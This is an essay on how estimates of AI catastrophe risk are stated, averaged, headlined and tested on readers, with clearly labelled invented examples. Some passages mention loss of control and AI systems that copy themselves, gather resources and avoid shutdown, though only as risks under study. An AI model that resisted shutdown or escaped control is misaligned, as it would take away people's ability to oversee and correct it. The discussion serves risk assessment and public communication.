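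Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that estimated the chance of AI progress speeding up so much that six years' worth, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, would take only two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The estimate rose to 18%, apparently from the superforecasters' 8%, on the condition that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Presenting disagreement this way is useful because it shows an official how far apart the two groups are and which development would bring them closer together.

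Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at most or all kinds of task. They call all four "plausible" and report little expert agreement about which is most likely. They also describe loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a risk of uncertain likelihood. They give no probability for it in their executive summary or in their discussion of the choices it presents to policymakers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes their finding that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely.

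"Plausible" here is used much like Kent's "possible", to describe outcomes that are important enough to plan for but have no agreed odds. Lohn's plausibility is quite different, because it is a number. Kent hoped that "possible" would prompt officials to prepare for a contingency, but warned that readers would become less responsive to the word if analysts used it too often. An official who learns that four very different futures are all plausible knows that she shouldn't plan for only one, but she still can't tell how to divide her budget between them.

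The contributors would have struggled to agree on one probability of catastrophe. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who has long warned about dangerous AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who opposes using such probabilities in policy. But they could have given separate estimates from different groups for loss of control, as they did for progress. "Views vary widely" could mean that experts range from 1% to 5% or from almost 0% to 90%, and a minister might respond very differently to each.

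Officials also need to know how old an assessment is. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. A minister who reads that conclusion a year later should ask whether it is still true. ODNI requires intelligence analysts to state whether a major judgement has changed since they last published it, and what new information or reasoning led to the change.

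## One number, a range or no number

The International AI Safety Report could summarise the risk of losing control of AI without giving a probability. Researchers and executives face the same choice when asked how likely AI is to kill everyone. Many give a number, and since September 2026 several critics have asked them to stop.

### How far apart the named estimates are

These are some of the best-known estimates, as Scribner and Shendruk list them:

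| Person | Role | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Above 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | Above 80% |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | About 20%, or 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | 10–20% |
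| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Above 0% |
| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly", which doesn't have to mean extinction, and the lists give no deadlines. Even professional forecasters overlook these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

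Definitions can't explain all of it, though. Percentages near 100 also look closer together than they are. An estimate of 95% leaves humanity a 1 in 20 chance, while an estimate of 99.99% leaves it 1 in 10,000, which is 500 times smaller. Evidence about systems nobody has built seems unlikely to justify an estimate as high as 99.99%.

Hinton gives estimates of AI risk, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. By giving a range, he at least avoids claiming that he can tell a 12% risk from an 18% one.

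### The case for leaving the number out

Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a percentage, because a percentage implies expertise and evidence that they lack. He points out that epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology to rely on during the Covid pandemic. He also objects that Hubinger left university in 2019 and that Coxon had spent only three years training AI models. This objection about experience is weaker, because Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and still calls his estimate a gut feeling, so a longer career doesn't seem to solve the problem.

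Shendruk adds that pooling experts' answers doesn't help, since the average of baseless numbers is also baseless. She is partly right, because averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones, and many people who estimate p(doom) have read the same few arguments. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against this for ordinary readers.

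Harford has a different worry, which would apply even to an accurate number. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they didn't ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a minister who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know which failure to guard against. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about which failures matter.

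Some people who are very worried about AI also want to drop the term. They argue that most people find explicit probabilities odd in everyday speech, and find extinction by AI odd too, so combining them makes both easier to dismiss. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change persuaded the public without making probabilities central to their message. One reply is that the idea of AI killing everyone is far stranger than any percentage, so removing the percentage won't make it sound normal. Both sides are guessing about how audiences react.

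The September episode is weak evidence that a warning doesn't need a number. Coxon gave none, and his post had roughly fifteen times as many views as Hubinger's. But views don't show whether the warning convinced anyone, and news coverage soon reported Hubinger's figure anyway.

### The case for publishing it

According to Valentine, people usually defend stating a probability by saying that it only reports the speaker's own state of mind. This is a good answer to people who accuse researchers of pretending to have a scientific model, but a poor one to Valentine's own objection that ordinary listeners assume there was a calculation whether or not the speaker meant to imply one.

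A better defence of giving a number is that the words people would use instead can hide disagreement. Valentine suggests that among his fellow rationalists, a community that likes to put numbers on beliefs, a 20% chance means something close to "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Those words would also suit a 3% or a 40% chance, so two experts could use them, appear to agree and want completely different policies. Sherman Kent's colleagues similarly agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" but meant different probabilities by it.

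Listeners also supply their own number when a speaker gives none. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war sounds reassuring to someone who thinks nuclear war very unlikely, but someone who gives it a 40% chance this century could conclude from the same words that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

Numbers also let other people check a forecaster's record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts of AI capabilities with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd could include his own forecasts, which were also too slow, because he had written down figures in March 2025. If everyone had only predicted "rapid progress", they could all claim to have been right.

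The results also count against Shendruk's view that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, at least on the speed of AI progress. They don't show that experts are any good at estimating the chance of extinction, and nobody can score those estimates.

Withholding a sincere estimate can mislead people too. Gold writes that AI poses serious risks, as any new technology this powerful does. A researcher who privately puts the risk of extinction at 10% could truthfully say the same, but listeners would probably think of risks like those of cars or nuclear power. The client in Valentine's example of the financial adviser would surely be even angrier if the adviser had believed there was a 10% risk of ruin but said only that all investments carry some risk.

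I think the critics have a good case against publishing a bare percentage, but a much weaker one against publishing a percentage with reasons. A figure carries less false authority if the speaker says it is a personal judgement and explains what it is based on. Harford's objection still applies, because people may argue about the figure and ignore the explanation.

### Showing the reasoning

Gowers gives an example of such an explanation. He wrote his October 2026 essay after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, a post he says he took because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He describes the debate in layers, starting with the arguments that occur to people at once, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill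 anyone. He now places the arguments he made then in the first layer.

Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he would owe his young grandson if he came to believe, say, that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. That figure is hypothetical, so anyone quoting him should take care not to present it as his p(doom).

An essay like this gives readers reasoning they can dispute. Someone who thinks that AI systems can't have wants can look for Gowers's reply and decide whether it works, whatever probability either of them assigns. But few people who read "more than 10%" in a headline would read several thousand words explaining why.

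Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, proposes a shorter test, that a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would change it. He divides a forecast of extinction by 2030 into steps that would all have to happen by the deadline: AI becomes dangerous, companies deploy it, it defeats the safeguards, and it kills everyone.

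He warns against simply multiplying guesses for such steps, because they may be linked. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four steps a 50% chance. If they are independent:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

But perhaps an AI capable enough to pass the first step would almost certainly pass the rest, in which case the total would be close to 50%. Readers can't tell from the total alone which view a forecaster holds, but they can if she also publishes the four guesses and says how they are linked.

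### Reasons to sound too sure or too cautious

Even sincere forecasters have reasons to adjust their numbers, and election forecasting shows that the pressure can push them in either direction. Less than a month before the 2016 US election, the cartoonist Scott Adams put the odds of Donald Trump winning in a landslide at 98%. Trump won with a minority of the votes, and Adams soon celebrated reaching 100,000 followers on Twitter. Audiences had rewarded him for boldly picking the winner and overlooked his mistake about the landslide. Forecasters who admit doubt can also lose their audience to rivals who sound certain, just as an honest car mechanic can lose customers.

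Other forecasters have more to lose from a bold mistake than to gain from a bold success. Nate Silver said in 2020 that he preferred fairly conservative choices, especially about unlikely outcomes. FiveThirtyEight's record up to 2019 fits that preference. Political outcomes that it gave a 20% chance happened about 14% of the time, and those it gave 80% happened about 88%, though these figures come from a small number of elections. A forecaster can produce this pattern just by assuming larger errors.

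A cautious forecaster in a two-way election moves their estimate towards 50%, but for the risk of extinction it isn't clear which direction is cautious. An engineer might consider it safer to overestimate a danger, while a professor who fears ridicule might think it safer to say 0.1%. Someone who starts at 0.1% and then allows for more ways they could be wrong will usually end up with a higher number, so they can look alarmist when they are being modest about their own judgement.

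Election forecasters also know that a result is coming. A p(doom) has no such check, so other rewards probably matter more, including attention, an employer's interests and the good opinion of friends. Gowers says that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years isn't an extreme view. A researcher in those circles may find it easier to say 20% than 0.2%, while the reverse may be true elsewhere. Economists who model forecasters have found that those who want to look accurate tend to stay near the consensus, while those competing to be the best tend to exaggerate what only they know. Both pressures exist in AI, so a reader who knows that forecasters have incentives still can't tell from that whether to adjust a number up or down.

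### When experts form two camps

Asking a panel reduces dependence on any one person's estimate, but the panel's average can describe a view that none of its members holds. Lohn illustrated belief and plausibility with groups from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

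If every panellist had given their own group's final median, the panel's mean would be about 10%, which is 10 points below the worried experts' figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'. The median would be even less helpful, because it could depend on a single panellist. With 11 people in each group it would also be about 10%, but one more sceptic would lower it to 0.12%, and one more worried expert would raise it to 20%.

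An average can still be useful in this situation. An official who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should act as though the risk were about 10%. But she would be wrong to think that the experts broadly agree on 10%, or that new evidence will move them only a little. If she learned which camp was right, her estimate should either double to about 20% or fall almost to zero.

A range can hide a split between two camps. "From 0.1% to 20%" could describe a divided panel or one whose members' estimates were spread evenly between those figures. The panel could instead publish how many members gave answers in each of several bands, such as below 1%, 1–5% and 5–20%, which would make any gap between two camps obvious.

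The study by Rosenberg and colleagues shows how much a pair of numbers can leave out. They chose people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show that AI experts in general fall into two camps. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They differed much more over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Some of this agreement comes from counting more outcomes as well as allowing more time.

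The camps may also disagree less about policy than about probability. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying should get the same response as a 25% chance.

This study also partly answers Harford. The participants started by exchanging numbers, then discussed why they differed, and could summarise each other's arguments well afterwards. But they hardly persuaded each other. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

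### Splitting the risk by type of harm

A survey can also replace one p(doom) with separate estimates for different harms. For the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted people from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, participants saw each other's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. They estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. These are the average chances they gave of a catastrophic outcome within five years:

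| Source of risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

A single figure would not show an official, for example, that the experts apparently thought sensible measures would remove more than half the risk from competition but only about two-fifths of the risk from centralised power.

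The breakdown also creates new ways to misstate the risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with odds of one in five that, within five years, AI will either become dangerously good at weapons or do harm that might kill millions of people. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost over $100 billion or caused something like a global collapse of democracy. The figures of roughly one in five also apply only if nobody takes extra precautions. With precautions, they fall to about one in eight.

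Readers may be tempted to combine the risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The catastrophes clearly aren't independent, and the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all the catastrophes tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask for a combined figure and warned readers not to infer one.

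The survey's published ranges could mislead people too. The interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty about the experts' average estimate. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, but the interval makes it look as if nearly all of them were within a few points of each other.

Another panel's answers suggest that these figures may be high. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if such an event occurs, they saw a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The 272 experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

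Intangible harms, the business-as-usual assumption and the use of averages instead of medians could account for some of the difference. The choice of experts could also contribute, since people who volunteer to assess a particular risk may be unusually worried about it.

### Forecasting losses that people can observe

The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) attempts to forecast disasters of many sizes. Four leading AI models each search the web and give their own probabilities, and the Institute publishes the median. In the launch forecasts of 10 September 2026, the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050.

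The Forecasting Research Institute also gives the range of the four models' forecasts for 2050, 1.5% to 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so if the median is 6% and the highest is 7.5%, the second lowest must be at least 4.5%. Three forecasts were therefore fairly close together and one was far lower. Publishing all four lets readers notice this.

Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050, not 6%. Both may have been correct when they were written, because the models make new forecasts every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). As election forecasters know well, news organisations want something new to report, but a good forecast seldom changes much from week to week, so reporters end up explaining movements that may be noise. A fall from 6% to 5% could reflect real news, a change in which models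 the Institute includes, or just noise.

The Institute trusts the models mainly because one of them matched superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions in July 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but points out that nobody knows how quickly their performance declines as the questions become less ordinary. Questions about a catastrophe unlike anything in history are about as far from ordinary as possible. Matching superforecasters is also weaker evidence on this subject than on most, because Todd found them among the worst at predicting AI progress.

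AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters are more promising, because people will be able to see whether those disasters happen. The models forecast the total harm from cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics, and AI systems acting against their users' intentions, at several levels of severity. Each level combines deaths, illness and financial damage. For example, one level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could reach it, so a headline that mentioned only the deaths would be wrong.

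Even a good record on smaller disasters may reveal little about the risk of extinction. Suppose that AI incidents killing at least a thousand people happen once a decade. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 800,000 times bigger. The chance of such a catastrophe in any decade is about 1 in 800,000 if frequency falls in proportion to size, but about 1 in 900 if it falls with the square root of size. These estimates differ by a factor of almost 900, and years of data on small incidents might not be enough to decide between them.

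Both calculations also assume that the largest disasters are bigger versions of the small ones. Hubinger fears superintelligence, which may not cause a smaller disaster, with a thousand deaths, that people could learn from first. Evidence about what AI systems can do and whether they resist control might therefore be more useful than a count of deaths. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the best question for bringing their two camps together was about this kind of evidence, namely whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

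## Writing and testing a risk statement

Anyone who publishes an estimate with its reasons has to fit both into a few sentences, which strangers will read quickly and reporters will shorten. Suppose that in November 2026 a panel of 60 experts on AI and forecasting answers this question: "If safety laws stay as they are now, what is the chance that AI systems, or people using them, will cause at least a billion deaths by the end of 2036?" The panel is fictional, so its answers are not evidence about the real risk.

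The median answer is 10%. Half of the answers lie between 2% and 25%, with a quarter below that range and a quarter above it. The experts then answer again, assuming that governments require independent testing of powerful AI, and their median falls to 6%.

### Choosing what to include

The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff calls a communication adequate if it contains the information people need for a decision, and if they can find and understand it. His definition appears in *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide he edited with two colleagues for the FDA, the American drug regulator.

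He decides which facts people need to know by asking how many of them would choose differently if they knew each one. He describes an analysis of a neck-artery operation that lowers the risk of a stroke. It estimated that 15% of patients should refuse the operation if they learned about the risk of death, 5% if they learned that it can itself cause a stroke, and 0.01% if they learned about broken teeth. A surgeon with little time should therefore explain the risks of death and stroke rather than the risk of broken teeth.

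Nobody seems to have done this analysis for AI estimates. My guess is that the deadline, the threshold for harm and the assumed policy matter most, because changing any of them can change experts' answers severalfold.

The order of items also matters. Fischhoff describes a comparison of six paint-stripper labels. Someone who read and followed the first five items would have got much more useful safety information from one label than from the others.

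### Four versions of one estimate

The news version is a single sentence:

Here is an invented example of a risk statement: "The typical expert on a 60-member panel sees a 10% chance that AI will cause at least a billion deaths by the end of 2036 if safety laws stay as they are now."

The public version has 120 words and starts with almost the same sentence, so a reporter who copies only the opening still gets most of the estimate:

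> In this invented example, the typical expert on a 60-member panel sees a 10% chance that AI will cause at least a billion deaths by the end of 2036 if safety laws stay as they are now. If governments made independent testing of powerful AI compulsory, the typical estimate would be 6%. A 10% chance is like the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 10 red balls and 90 white ones. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance below 2%, and another quarter put it above 25%. All these figures are personal judgements, because nothing like this has happened before and nobody could calculate the risk from past cases. The panel answered in November 2026. The full question follows.

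The policymaker's paragraph keeps the two assumptions side by side and puts confidence in a separate sentence from likelihood:

> In this invented example, 60 experts in November 2026 estimated the chance that AI will cause at least a billion deaths by the end of 2036. Their median estimate was 10% assuming no new safety laws, with half of the answers between 2% and 25%. The median was 6% assuming compulsory independent testing of powerful AI. Confidence in both figures is low because the experts had no comparable past events to draw on. Readers can compare the two medians to judge a testing law, but neither accounts for the chance that such a law passes. The experts did not estimate the chance of human extinction.

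The last version is a caption for a chart that marks each answer on a scale from 0% to 100%:

> *This example is invented.* How likely is AI to cause at least a billion deaths by the end of 2036, if safety laws stay as they are now? Each dot is one answer from a panel of 60 experts in November 2026. The line marks the median, 10%. Half of the answers fall in the shaded band, from 2% to 25%. The band shows how much the experts disagree. The true risk could lie outside it.

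Each choice has a reason, but the evidence behind the reasons varies a lot:

| Choice | Reason | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: "at least a billion deaths" | "Doom" is vague, and "a tenth of humanity" would put a second 10% in the sentence | Direct AI evidence that the threshold changes experts' answers; judgement about readers |
| Window: "by the end of 2036" | Reporters confused "the next decade" with "the end of the decade" | Direct AI evidence from news stories, but no experiment |
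| Condition: present safety laws | The estimate would be different under other laws | Direct AI evidence from expert surveys; judgement about readers |
| A figure instead of "unlikely" | People read very different numbers into the same word | Climate experiments |
| Spread: 2% and 25% | The median alone hides the disagreement | Trust experiments with official statistics; judgement that they apply to experts' opinions |
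| Comparison: balls in a bag | It shows the size of the chance without likening AI to a familiar danger | Judgement |
| What can be done: the 6% | Readers may give up if they think nothing will help | Weak direct AI evidence from Roniger's trial; judgement |

The main reason to test the statement before releasing it is that none of these choices is based on an experiment in which people saw the same AI estimate in different forms.

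### A version to avoid

A careless or unscrupulous writer could turn the same answers into this:

> *This is an invented example of a bad risk statement.* Experts now warn of up to a 25% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within years unless we act, with 250 million deaths expected.

Nearly every phrase has something wrong with it:

- "Experts" doesn't tell readers who answered or how many did.
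- "Now warn" suggests that the risk has risen, which one survey can't show.
- "Up to a 25% chance" makes the top of the middle half look like a maximum, though a quarter of the panel gave higher answers.
- "Could" may mean only that AI will be able to do it.
- "Wipe out humanity" replaces the outcome. A billion deaths would leave more than seven billion people alive.
- "Within years" fits almost any deadline.
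- "Unless we act" implies that action would remove the danger, but the panel still gave 6% with compulsory testing.
- "250 million deaths expected" comes from multiplying a billion by 25%. A disaster of that size would not even count as the catastrophe in the question.

### Surviving the headline

A writer should assume that most people will see only the headline figure. Hubinger's post made shortening fairly easy, because one short sentence contained the speaker, the number and the window. Even so, headlines often lost part of it. Two of them dropped the number altogether, 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) and The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). This is what seven headlines kept:

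| Headline | Figure | Window | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | More than 10% | Next 10 years | One researcher |
| Fox Business | Over 10% | Next decade | One researcher |
| Maxwell | 10% | 10 years | One researcher |
| CBS News | More than 10% | None | One researcher |
| Chen | 10% | By 2030 (wrong) | Coxon (wrong) |
| 650 KENI | None | "Soon" | One researcher |
| The News International | None | None | "Researchers" |

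Five of the seven kept a figure, but only three kept the right window. These are examples, not a random sample, so the proportions mean little. An accurate article doesn't make up for a bad headline. Chen's article reports both men's forecasts correctly under a headline that mixes them up. Fox Business kept the window in its headline but dropped it from the shorter browser title, which also presented a personal opinion as something a senior Anthropic official "admits".

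Research on press releases suggests putting the most important qualifications in the claim. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with nine British press offices and 312 releases. For a random selection of releases, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat, or both. News headlines then matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested changes to the claims, and 52% when they had not. The difference is small partly because many of the other releases already had suitable wording. When the claims in the final release matched the evidence, news headlines did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the claims did not.

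Even when a press release included a separate caveat, only 20% of news stories did. These last comparisons are correlational, because press officers could reject the suggestions, but Adams and colleagues found no sign that careful wording reduced a release's news coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) likewise cites earlier work in which exaggerated releases did not get more coverage.

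For an AI estimate, this means putting the time window and the source in the same clause as the number. The publisher should also write the headline, because otherwise someone else will. One example is "Typical expert on panel sees 10% chance before 2037 of AI causing a billion deaths." This headline omits the condition, which I would drop before the window because the resulting error is limited in this example. If the only possibilities are present law and compulsory testing, the panel's answers imply an overall risk between 6% and 10%. Without a window, readers could take the 10% to apply to next year or to the next thousand years.

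Readers also shorten a risk statement when they repeat it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier had people pass information about risks from one person to the next. The content gradually disappeared, while people's sense of danger spread and grew. A publisher can check for this cheaply by asking some readers to describe the statement to a friend in one sentence, then showing those sentences to new readers and asking them what the experts estimated.

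### A test before release

The main test should randomly assign adults to read the news sentence, the public version, the chart with its caption, or a text on another subject. If people chose what to read, the test couldn't show whether differences in their responses came from the text or from the kind of people who chose it. Julie Downs gives a similar example in the FDA guide, where diners who order from the children's menu probably drink fewer martinis, but not because of the menu.

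At least a week earlier, a separate survey should ask everyone for their own estimate of the risk and their views on policy. After reading, they would answer questions on six measures (the control group would skip those about the statement):

| Measure | Question or task | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What chance did the experts give, of what, and by when? | Many people answer "25%" or "extinction", or give no date |
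| Inferred probability | How likely do you think this is? | One version moves people's estimates much further than another with the same figure |
| Certainty | How strong is the evidence behind the figure? | People think someone calculated it from past cases |
| Perceived efficacy | Could new laws reduce the risk, and could you help bring them about? | Readers feel less able to help than the control group |
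| Policy support | Should governments make independent testing compulsory? | Support rises in one party and falls in the other |
| Costly action | You have a £2 bonus. Will you keep it or give some to an AI safety charity or a children's hospital? | People would change their gift after learning the correct figure |

Donating the bonus costs people real money. Downs warns that people often give the answers they think a researcher wants, and that stated intentions predict behaviour poorly. Including the hospital helps to separate concern about AI from general generosity.

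A follow-up survey about four weeks later should repeat the questions and offer another bonus. Someone who can repeat "10% by the end of 2036" after a minute may remember only "AI" and "a billion deaths" a month later. The follow-up would also show whether any worry or willingness to act had lasted.

Publishers should test the paragraph for policymakers on officials, but few could recruit thousands of them. A study that splits 400 officials between two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, so it can reliably detect only fairly large effects. Asking a dozen officials to think aloud as they read would probably reveal more about what confuses them.

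### How many readers

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each version needs:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations:

*n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570

The four groups therefore need about 6,280 people in total. The study has to start with more if the follow-up is to have the same power. Yang and colleagues lost a third of their participants over the few weeks around the midterm elections. At that rate, the study would have to start with about 9,420 people, or 2,355 per group.

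A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is roughly a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of readers who recall the estimate correctly. Among ten million readers, that would be half a million more people who know what the experts said. The same sample is less able to detect changes in rare actions. If 5% of one group give money, the test could reliably detect a rise only if at least about 7.4% of the other group did.

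Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take only a quarter as many people, about 390 per version. That might be too few, since wording effects are often smaller than that. The publisher should also name one main measure in advance, preferably recall. If the six measures are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even when the two versions have identical effects.

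A publisher with almost no money can catch common misreadings of a risk statement by asking 25 people to explain it. In Westwood's election experiment, 8.6% of people who saw only a win probability mistook it for a vote share. If a statement about AI risk confuses the same proportion of readers, a test with 25 people has an 89% chance of finding at least one who misreads it.

### Informing and persuading

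The test may show that the clearest version is not the one that prompts the most people to act. In the FDA guide, Noel Brewer argues that the choice between them depends on the aim. Trying to change behaviour makes sense when experts know what people should do, such as throw away contaminated eggs. When the best choice is uncertain or depends on a person's values, as with treatment after a raised prostate test result, the aim should be to help people understand. An AI risk estimate is closer to the prostate case because experts disagree widely and no single action is right for every reader.

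*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), which the statistician David Spiegelhalter co-wrote, similarly advises communicators to inform rather than persuade, to offer balance without false balance, to disclose uncertainties, to state the quality of the evidence and to warn people about likely misinformation.

These rules can conflict with a campaign's goals. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,034 British adults read either a persuasive text about a new nuclear power station, based on government documents, or a balanced version that followed the five rules. People trusted the balanced text slightly more (4.92 versus 4.70 on a seven-point scale), and the difference was largest among those who disliked nuclear power. But readers of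 the persuasive text supported the power station more. The researchers had not measured support beforehand, so they can't tell whether one text raised it or the other lowered it. In a similar experiment on Covid-19 vaccines, the two styles produced no significant difference in trust or in willingness to be vaccinated.

Admitting that evidence is weak can also reduce readers' trust. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* describes an experiment in which people told that the evidence for eye protection against Covid-19 was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less willing to wear the protection, than people told it was of high quality. Some readers may likewise put less trust in a statement that calls its figures "personal judgements". That is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and the writer shouldn't try to prevent it.

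Suppose 5% of people who read the clear version give money and 7% of those who read a more frightening one do. A campaigner who believes there is a 10% chance of a billion deaths could argue that the extra donations justify a few mistaken beliefs. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* allows that authorities may be justified in persuading people when they have good grounds for knowing what is best, as with seat belts. But it warns that hiding important uncertainty or disagreement can hold back research and damage trust. A campaigner who hides the panel's disagreement also decides for readers which experts to believe.

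The test can show whether the frightening version works by misleading people. At the end, every reader would see the full question and the panel's answers again, and could change their donation. If the extra donations disappear, they came from a misunderstanding, and the campaign should not use that version. If they remain, the frightening version may have conveyed something true that the clear one left out, such as what a billion deaths would mean. The writer should then add that to the clear version and test it again.

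A campaign group can ask readers to support a law. It should publish its estimate clearly first and then argue for the law in its own name, so that readers can accept the estimate even if they reject the law. Kerr and colleagues note that a message could combine all the recommended information with an open recommendation, but they did not test one.
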